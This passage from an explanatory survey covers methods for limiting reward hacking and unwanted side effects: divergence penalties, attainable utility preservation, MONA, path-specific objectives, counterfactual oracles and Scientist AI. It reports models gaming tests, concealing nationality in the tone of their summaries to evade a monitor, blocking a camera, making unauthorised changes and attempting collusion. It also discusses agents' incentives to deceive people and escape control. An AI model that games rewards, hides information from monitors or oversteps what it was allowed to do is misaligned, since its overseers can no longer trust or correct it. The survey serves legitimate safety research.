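Most developers who train language models on human preferences already limit optimisation in another way. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a base model, and so maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here *U* is the score from the reward model, *π* is the model in training, *π*₀ is the base model and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Because the KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even if the model very occasionally does something bizarre.

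Suppose a faulty reward model gives bonuses to certain meaningless answers, with the largest bonuses for the rarest answers. The table shows three ways to exploit this. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how much the model has changed.

| Bonus in points | Frequency in the base model | Frequency after training | Average gain in score | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
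|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.0013 | 100 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.000017 | 100 |

In the last row, the model gives one meaningless answer in a million and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average score has risen by 10 points and its KL penalty is almost zero, but its answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that extreme scores become rarer only slowly. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 would do much less damage, because it could raise the frequency of the first answer to at most 1 in 10,000, which would add a tenth of a point.

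The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training might never find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. The scores of two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were mostly consistent with light tails. The researchers then searched for nonsense that the larger model would score very highly. A chatbot that gave the best example they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points. Its KL divergence would be about 13, more than that of picking the best of 8,192 answers, so the penalty would easily prevent this behaviour.

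That is reassuring about those two models, but the theorem that guarantees good results with light tails also assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which the researchers doubt is true in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked as well as it has. Developers can avoid the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward for each answer.

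### The chi-squared alternative

The chi-squared divergence stays at 100 in all three rows of the table, because it penalises an answer much more heavily as the answer becomes more unusual for the base model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose using it to prevent reward hacking. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* in the situations the base policy meets. If optimisation raises the proxy by *g* standard deviations, they prove that the true reward changes by at least

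$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak. They train an agent against the worst true reward that is compatible with the correlation, and derive the bound

$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a gain of one standard deviation on the proxy, the two bounds are as follows.

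| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in true reward, first bound | Second bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| 2 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The second bound helps most when the policy has moved no further from the base than it needed to for the proxy improvement. Once the divergence reaches 4, neither bound rules out a policy that is worse than the base, even though the proxy improvement is the same in every row.

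Laidlaw and colleagues also use a penalty that compares two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares the actions that the policies would take in the same situation. The difference matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time to save money stayed close to the base policy in its individual actions, but sent patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

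They tested these penalties in five simulated environments. In the traffic simulation, an agent rewarded for average speed learned to block motorway entrances so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. In the language-model test, they didn't train on the true reward.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Watering tomatoes |
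|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy also allowed a large improvement in glucose control, where the usual penalty allowed none. In the language-model test, the chi-squared penalty's advantage was only 0.13 points, about half the variation between repeated runs with the KL penalty. The "true" reward in that test was a larger reward model. When a chatbot gives a single answer, comparing occupancy is the same as comparing actions, so this test couldn't show whether using occupancy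 helps. Occupancy may matter more for language-model agents that take many steps.

These figures also make the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. As Liu and colleagues point out, a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength that way. Both bounds also require that the policy never does anything the base policy would never do. Liu and colleagues found that trained policies still broke this requirement, because the network that estimates how unusual a situation is had received too little training. More training reduced the problem. In two environments the network detected no such situations, but they warn that it may have missed them. Their own method gave better worst-case results and similar true rewards.

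All these penalties discourage a system from discovering anything the base model would rarely do. Marklund and colleagues, whose Goldilocks theorem supports a moderate amount of optimisation, note that staying near a base model also limits the value a system can produce. An original proof and an original way of cheating can be equally far from the base model, so the divergence can't be used to tell them apart.

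### Penalties for side effects

Designers could instead let an agent behave unusually but penalise it for changing its surroundings. In the standard example, a robot has to cross a room and can save time by knocking over a vase. The penalty is meant to protect the vase even though the designers forgot to mention it.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues propose a measure called relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It compares the current state *s*ₜ with a baseline state *s*′ₜ, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing:

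$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The reachability *R*(*x*; *s*) is 0 if the robot can't get from state *x* to state *s*, and otherwise increases towards 1 as the number of steps needed falls. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. If a room has two vases and we ignore the number of steps, breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both raises the penalty to 0.75. A simpler penalty that only checked whether the robot could restore the original room would be just as high for one broken vase as for two, so it wouldn't discourage the robot from breaking the second vase after the first.

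The choice of baseline causes more trouble. If designers compare the present with the starting state, the robot is penalised for changes that other people make. A robot in a sushi restaurant might stop customers from eating, because eating can't be undone. Comparing the present with what would have happened without the robot avoids this, but can give the robot an incentive to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the robot, some measures of change count the rescued vase as a side effect. The robot can then reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt.

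A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks a minute after the robot puts it on a belt, designers also have to simulate what happens next. Krakovna and colleagues tested these methods in small gridworlds built to expose bad incentives, and found that relative reachability with a stepwise baseline avoided them, while simpler combinations failed. But a stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for useful offsetting. If the robot spills water, the puddle becomes part of the new baseline, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to mop it up.

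### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Designers give the agent several auxiliary reward functions, which it doesn't pursue. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write its objective as

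$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

Here *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*, and *a*₀ is the baseline action, usually doing nothing.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for crossing the room through the vase and 8 for going round it. It has three auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each if it stood still, for a total of 30. Breaking the vase lowers its score for arranging flowers from 10 to 0 and raises its score for collecting broken pottery from 10 to 12. These changes add up to 12, and dividing by 30 gives 0.4. If going round changes the scores by 0.3 in total, the same division gives 0.01.

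| *λ* | Break the vase | Go round | Stand still | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 7.99 | 0 | break the vase |
| 10 | 6 | 7.9 | 0 | go round |
| 100 | −30 | 7 | 0 | go round |
| 1,000 | −390 | −2 | 0 | stand still |

In this example, the robot behaves well for any *λ* between about 5 and 800, but designers don't know the right range in advance. The penalty also depends on how well the robot could already do on the auxiliary goals. If it could already score 100 on each, the same broken vase would count as 0.04 instead of 0.4, and with *λ* = 10 the robot would break it. An agent that has gained a lot of power may therefore receive a smaller penalty for the same damage.

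Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in ability as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses. For example, AUP penalises a robot for picking up a master key if the key lets it do better at many auxiliary goals. This makes AUP a fairly direct response to the power-seeking theorems, which also measure power roughly by how well an agent can achieve a range of goals.

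*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* found that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards made agents in gridworlds avoid side effects while completing their tasks. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the method to SafeLife, a larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary reward prevented many side effects there, with a modest loss of performance. SafeLife is still much simpler than an office computer. If an agent could keep or delete each of just 100 files, there would be about 10³⁰ possible combinations, so averaging over all of them would be impossible, and estimating the agent's best performance on even one auxiliary goal would be difficult.

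*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that these penalties protect the agent's own options. A robot that locks someone in a room but keeps the key can still do almost everything it could before. The penalty counts the prisoner's lost options only if losing them affects how well the robot can achieve its auxiliary goals.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Shah and colleagues point out in their discussion of safe fallbacks that some systems have to keep making adjustments to stay safe. If the baseline for a self-driving car is letting go of the wheel, steering round a bend counts as a large side effect because it prevents a crash.

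### Side effects of language-model agents

Overman and Bayati adapted AUP for language models. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker models that act as overseers, and penalised an action according to how far those scores differed from the scores for a safe baseline action. They also adjusted the strength of the penalty during use:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

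Here *ℓ*ₜ is the harm observed at step *t*, *α* is the highest rate of harm the designers will accept, and *η* is the size of the adjustment. If *α* is 10%, one violation raises *λ* as much as nine harmless steps lower it. The researchers prove that, whatever situations arise, the long-run rate of harm converges to at most *α* if the baseline action is harmless and the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

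The test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying or stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played one of the games ten times for 100 steps, with five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
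| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% with no detectable loss of reward, but the strictest reduced reward by over a quarter. The test made the task easier for the method by using the action with the fewest violations as the baseline at each step, so the method already had a good measure of the harm it was trying to prevent. The method also learns from violations after they happen, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The overseers' scores needn't reflect what an agent could do later, so the result is little evidence about AUP's original idea of preserving future options.

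*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most research on side effects in language-model agents measures them without training agents to avoid them. Some software does block actions that are hard to reverse. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change they made against a list of the changes the user had authorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email might also comment on an internal ticket about the same problem.

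Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two had the same subject. The models were instructed to ask what the user meant, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of these tasks. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

A general penalty on change would handle many of these cases badly. Sending an email can't be undone, so a penalty on irreversible actions applies equally to the reply the user requested and to one sent to the wrong person. A list of authorised changes distinguishes the two, but someone has to write it for each task, and it covers only the consequences they thought to include.

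## Limits on time horizon and on channels of influence

Designers who can't list every unwanted effect can try to remove the system's incentive to cause them. They can stop rewarding each step for its later consequences, so that the system gains nothing by setting up a trick in advance. They can also write an objective that ignores effects achieved through a particular channel, such as changing what people want.

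### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which targets multi-step reward hacking, where a system gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to solve it. The reward for the code depends on how many of the model's own tests it passes. Another model checks that the tests are correct, but nothing checks their thoroughness.

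These invented figures show the difference between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the code | Credit for the tests in ordinary training | Credit for the tests in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| One easy test, repeated ten times | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training credits the first step with all the reward that follows, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits each step only with its own reward, so writing easy tests gives the model no advantage, even if nobody notices the trick.

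With immediate rewards alone, a system might never learn to make useful preparations. MONA therefore adds an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be. In situation *s*, training favours the action *a* with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the action led to. If the overseer approved of thoroughness, the varied tests would score higher. The system can therefore learn long plans, but training encourages only steps that seem useful to the overseer.

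Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's forecasts are perfect. If the overseer can only predict how well a human expert would do after each possible step, MONA still does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the step that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Both proofs assume that training optimises the combined reward perfectly.

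### Three experiments

For the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with each method, using the same rewards. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. After about 500 steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. The model with ordinary training earned more reward, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

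In the second task, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. A monitor penalises references to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

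Models trained with MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinarily trained models scored much higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. These models had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the model described this as a very low ratio of debt to income, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the applicant had little money to spare. Changing nationalities greatly reduced the scores of the ordinarily trained models but left the scores of the MONA models unchanged.

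In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that later rewards can teach a model to pass itself hidden information, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes the concealment.

In the third task, Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole on a small grid, but it earns a point for every box it pushes in. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports how often agents blocked the camera, using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. Heath also tried replacing the original overseer, which knew the intended solution, with one that had learned from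 examples.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original data, so they are not an independent replication. The last row is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe. It comes from one run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and the agent usually fails, so it has little opportunity to cheat. Heath acknowledges that longer training might make the agent more useful or bring the cheating back.

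Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent optimised, and found that it cheated more often with longer horizons. When they added errors to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good results without cheating. In another run, they started with an agent that always cheated, and training with MONA stopped the cheating, so MONA can work even after an agent has discovered the trick.

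In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude in a series of auctions. The bidders tried secret signals, such as an opening bid of 0.0001, but never settled on a way to collude, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

### How approval can fail

An overseer might try to improve its forecasts by checking what a step leads to, but this can bring the cheating back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model make a decision from each summary, and based their approval of the summary on the result. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this helped the fixed model reach the right answer. A prediction market carries a similar risk, because traders might notice the hidden information and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that anything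 was wrong.

Under MONA, a system also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. The overseer could ask for an explanation, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make cheating within a single step more likely. Human overseers may be poor at resisting misleading explanations, since inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones in the experiments with chatbots and debaters. A model can also cheat without explaining anything, as in the programming task, where it could write code that contained the answers to its tests. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

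MONA's main drawback is that an overseer will probably reject a brilliant step that looks like a mistake. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues thought it would be hard to train a system to find such a move with MONA. They also thought the systems of the time probably didn't need it, and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

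The attack on Hugging Face may strengthen the case for having an overseer judge each command without seeing its result. In OpenAI's earlier training, such an overseer might have rejected the agent's break-in on the mock social network, if they understood the command.

Even then, MONA removes only the incentive that comes from this part of training, and a model may have acquired long-term goals elsewhere. Developers could also restore the incentive by training several models with MONA and keeping the one with the best long-term results, much as the copying step did in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service.

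### Finding incentives in a diagram

Some systems need to pursue outcomes over a long period, and designers may object only to some of the channels through which a system could achieve them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find these channels. Each diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its objective, and others for relevant facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

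In the causal diagram for the recommender example, the system chooses posts to maximise clicks. An arrow runs from posts to clicks, because people click on what they see. Another runs from posts to the user's later preferences, and a third from those preferences to clicks. The system can therefore gain clicks by finding posts the user already likes or by changing what the user likes.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its best achievable score depends on how its decision affects that variable. To test this, we keep the agent's best decision but give the variable the value it would have had under a different decision. The incentive exists if this can change the expected score.

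Suppose a service can show a user one of three feeds for a month. These are the clicks it would get per 100 posts.

| Feed | With the preferences the feed produces | With the preferences the ordinary mix would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 50 | 50 |
| Outrage | 70 | 40 |
| True crime | 60 | 55 |

The outrage feed gets the most clicks. But it would get only 40 clicks if the user's preferences had developed as they would with the ordinary mix. The system therefore has an incentive to control the user's preferences.

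The diagram can rule out such an incentive before anyone knows these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive to control a variable is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the objective. The user's original preferences affect clicks, but the system can't change them, so it has no incentive to control them. The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and a path shows only that one could exist. The designer also has to draw the arrows correctly, because if they forget that posts affect preferences, the recommender will wrongly appear safe.

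To remove the path, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The recommender then can't improve its score by changing the user. The prediction must not include the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post as if it were the only one the service had offered.

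### Scoring clicks as if preferences had not been influenced

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. They call part of the world delicate if designers find it hard to say what they want for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. People's preferences are an example. A path-specific objective counts the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part. For a recommender, the score is

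$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

where *a* is the feed the system chooses and *Z* with the subscript *ā* stands for the preferences the user would have had under a default feed.

The last column of the table gives these scores with the ordinary mix as the default. Outrage falls from 70 to 40, so the system chooses true crime, which scores 55. That feed also changes the user's preferences, since it would actually get 60 clicks, but the system doesn't choose it for that reason. The change is a side effect, and the objective does nothing to prevent it.

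A path-specific objective, unlike a penalty for changing preferences, gives the system no reason to stop people from changing their minds. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route, because its score is calculated as if the person stays where they are. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route, and the objective gives it no reason to help them out of the river.

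The scores are hard to calculate because nobody can observe how a user would respond to a tenth outrage post if their preferences were those of someone who had seen nine ordinary posts. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone generally can't identify such effects over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. The researchers suggest simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a rule for how preferences normally develop, or holding preferences at their starting values.

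The researchers tested all three methods in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, changing the score that decided which networks to copy. Each method reduced the drift in readers' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Readers' loyalty changed as much as before, which the researchers intended because they consider it acceptable to win loyalty with good service. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end.

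Preferences still drifted under all three methods. They drifted somewhat even when the service chose articles at random, because the simulated readers came to like whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that undirected influence rarely does harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions, whether or not the algorithm had any incentive to do so.

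### Restricting long-term planning by law

MONA and path-specific objectives depend on developers choosing to use them. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose a legal limit instead. They argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to reveal this. They conclude that governments should ban developers from building such agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

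The claim about testing is important because if tests could reliably identify the dangerous agents, regulators could allow the others. Tests of current agents do find forbidden behaviour, but the agents in *Instrumental Choices* that suspected a test mostly avoided the shortcut. A more capable planner would have more reason to behave well until the test was over. The claim about incentives needs more qualification, because an agent can have a reason to escape control and still have stronger reasons not to try, as Carlsmith's comparison of takeover with peaceful alternatives shows.

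A ban would also need a workable definition. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a later paper that Cohen co-wrote, objects that the same model can count as an agent or not depending on whether people label its outputs "moves" or "classifications". The label matters less once the outputs control something. Time horizons are harder to define, because a model that MONA trains one step at a time can still carry out a long plan. A law that covered only the horizon used in training would permit that model, as well as any short-horizon model that someone later connected to planning software. The law could cover behaviour instead, but regulators would then have to rely on the tests that Cohen and colleagues distrust.

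Planning software also makes enforcement harder. *Position* (2025) argues that the scale of computation is a poor guide to risk when an agent's abilities come mainly from computation during use. It proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could observe these sequences once an agent is in use, but by then the developer would already have built it, which Cohen and colleagues want to prevent.

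The lost benefits could be large. Even *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which warns about long-term planning, describes today's generalist agents as "undeniably useful". People could still use permitted systems for long projects by approving one step at a time, but the work would be slower, and they might reject good ideas they didn't understand.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Why We Should Strategize on Governance* recommends monitoring agents before deciding on more specific rules. It also discusses a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues to give agents IDs. Kolt co-wrote the proposal for a ban too, and a government could adopt both proposals. IDs would help investigators trace an agent that had caused damage, but would be much less useful against one that people could no longer stop.

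## Predictors designed to have no stake in outcomes

A government that banned long-term planning agents could still use AI systems to forecast epidemics or check engineering plans. But a forecaster can improve its score by influencing events if that score depends on what happens after people read its forecasts. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this incentive while keeping the forecasts.

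### Scoring only the answers that nobody read

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that chooses each answer as if nobody will read it. A random device occasionally hides an answer from the users. An automated system later checks the hidden answer against what happened, and only hidden answers count towards the oracle's score.

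Suppose 40% of concerts sell out when the ticket website shows no forecast, so the oracle's best answer is 40%. When the site publishes that figure, 44% of concerts sell out, so the forecast is slightly wrong. But the oracle gains nothing by forecasting 100%, because its score never depends on how readers react.

This design suits warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If an oracle warns that a dam will fail and engineers repair it, the warning was useful even though the predicted failure never happened. The paper also describes a variant that hides answers only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so real users always get them.

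The design can't serve anyone who needs a forecast that stays accurate after publication, such as a central bank announcing expected inflation. It is also a poor fit for questions whose answers can't be scored automatically. If scientists must read and test a proposed vaccine to judge it, a proposal that stays hidden never gets a score. Forecasts about the distant future can't be scored until that time arrives.

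Hidden answers can also leak through repeated questions. Hudson and Treutlein expect that operators who don't get an answer will rephrase the question and ask again. If the operators publish the second answer, which will probably be similar to the first, it may influence the event used to score the first. The LessWrong discussion *Oracle paper* considers having the oracle assume that all its later answers will be hidden too. But the oracle would then be predicting a strange world in which its users keep asking and never get an answer.

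A second company's oracle causes a similar problem. Each oracle ignores its own influence but takes account of the other's published forecast. Hudson and Treutlein argue that the two forecasts can then be consistent with each other only at fixed points, which the design was supposed to avoid. For the bank where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% could each come true, two such oracles might settle on any of the three.

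### Making two forecasters compete

A counterfactual oracle can tell a doctor what will happen if she gets no forecast, but to choose a treatment she needs to know what would happen under each one. A single adviser can gain by lying about the treatment whose results are harder to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows that adding a second adviser can remove this gain.

In one of Hudson's examples, patients have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. A single adviser could claim that 95% of patients die with extra care, leading the doctors to give ordinary care and cutting the adviser's expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.09.

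Now suppose there are two advisers, each scored as its rival's error minus its own. For each treatment, the doctors believe the more favourable forecast, and they choose the treatment that then looks best. Both advisers are honest about ordinary care.

| Deaths forecast with extra care (first adviser, second adviser) | Care given | First adviser's error | Second adviser's error | First adviser's score |
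|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% | extra | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 95%, 20% | extra | 0.72 | 0.16 | −0.56 |
| 95%, 95% | ordinary | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

Steering the doctors to ordinary care lowers both errors by the same amount, so neither adviser gains an advantage over the other. If both are lying, either one can gain 0.56 by telling the truth, because the doctors will then give extra care and the rival's forecast will be badly wrong.

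Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters, the decision-maker takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it in every equilibrium, meaning every situation where no forecaster can gain by changing its own report. Forecasts for the rejected actions can still be somewhat wrong. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores, and that the decision-maker sticks to a suitable rule. The options must also be detailed enough, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts can still influence which dish she orders.

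Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule (one that doesn't favour particular outcomes) creates this incentive for honesty. Developers are therefore unlikely to create it by accident.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that forecasters care only about their scores. In the last row of the table, both advisers lie and score 0, the same as if both were honest. Two copies of a model that had acquired a preference for ordinary care could therefore both lie without lowering their scores.

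Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training method that rewarded models for influencing the decision. Forecast accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving with zero-sum scoring, whereas without it the forecasts became less accurate across all the actions and the results soon stopped improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. But the competing forecasts came from the same small model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether more capable systems would collude.

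### Scientist AI

In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed a system called Scientist AI. It would generate theories to explain data and use them to estimate probabilities, without pursuing goals. People could use it for research, including research on building smarter systems safely, or to check what AI agents propose to do. To rule out self-fulfilling forecasts, the paper suggested it could make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

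In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that forecasts the effects of its own answers, but those effects play no part in its training. They call it disinterested because training gives it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

### Separating what people say from what is true

A language model trained on human writing learns to produce what people would write, including their lies and their goals. Bengio and colleagues propose first converting that writing into records of who said what, and when, a step they call contextualisation. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would go into the data as facts.

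Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose half of these products are safe, and companies describe 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones as safe. A model that imitates companies will output "safe" about 88% of the time. But a company's claim should raise the probability that its product is safe only from 50% to 54%. If an independent laboratory that is right 90% of the time also finds the product safe, the probability rises to 91%.

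To learn this kind of reasoning, the predictor has to treat the product's safety as an unobserved fact that might explain the statements. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a component called the Explainer to include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations whenever someone makes a claim. They expect facts to be good explanations because one fact can account for many statements by different people.

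The risk is that the system might interpret "the product is safe" as something like "reputable sources say the product is safe". The two meanings fit the data equally well where reputable sources are always right or nobody has caught their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning should eventually conflict with measurements, translations and other related statements. They present this as an assumption to test, and suggest checking whether the system gives different answers when asked what is true and when asked what people say.

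### Training without feedback from the world

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a prior on the whole dataset. The prior covers a very wide range of causal theories and might favour those with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so training can only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, though it can still be wrong if the data are poor.

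In consequence-invariant training, the dataset stays fixed throughout, and developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select predictors for the consequences of their answers, real or predicted. This is stricter than MONA, which still rewards each step for its immediate results. It also forbids developers from choosing among finished versions by their accuracy in use, which is how the company chose among its traffic forecasters in fifty cities.

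Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement as a symmetry. Suppose published forecasts can push a marker left or right along a line, and nothing known before deployment distinguishes the two directions. If we swap left and right throughout, training must treat the swapped predictor the same way as the original. Training therefore can't favour a predictor that pushes the marker towards 5 over one that pushes it equally hard towards −5.

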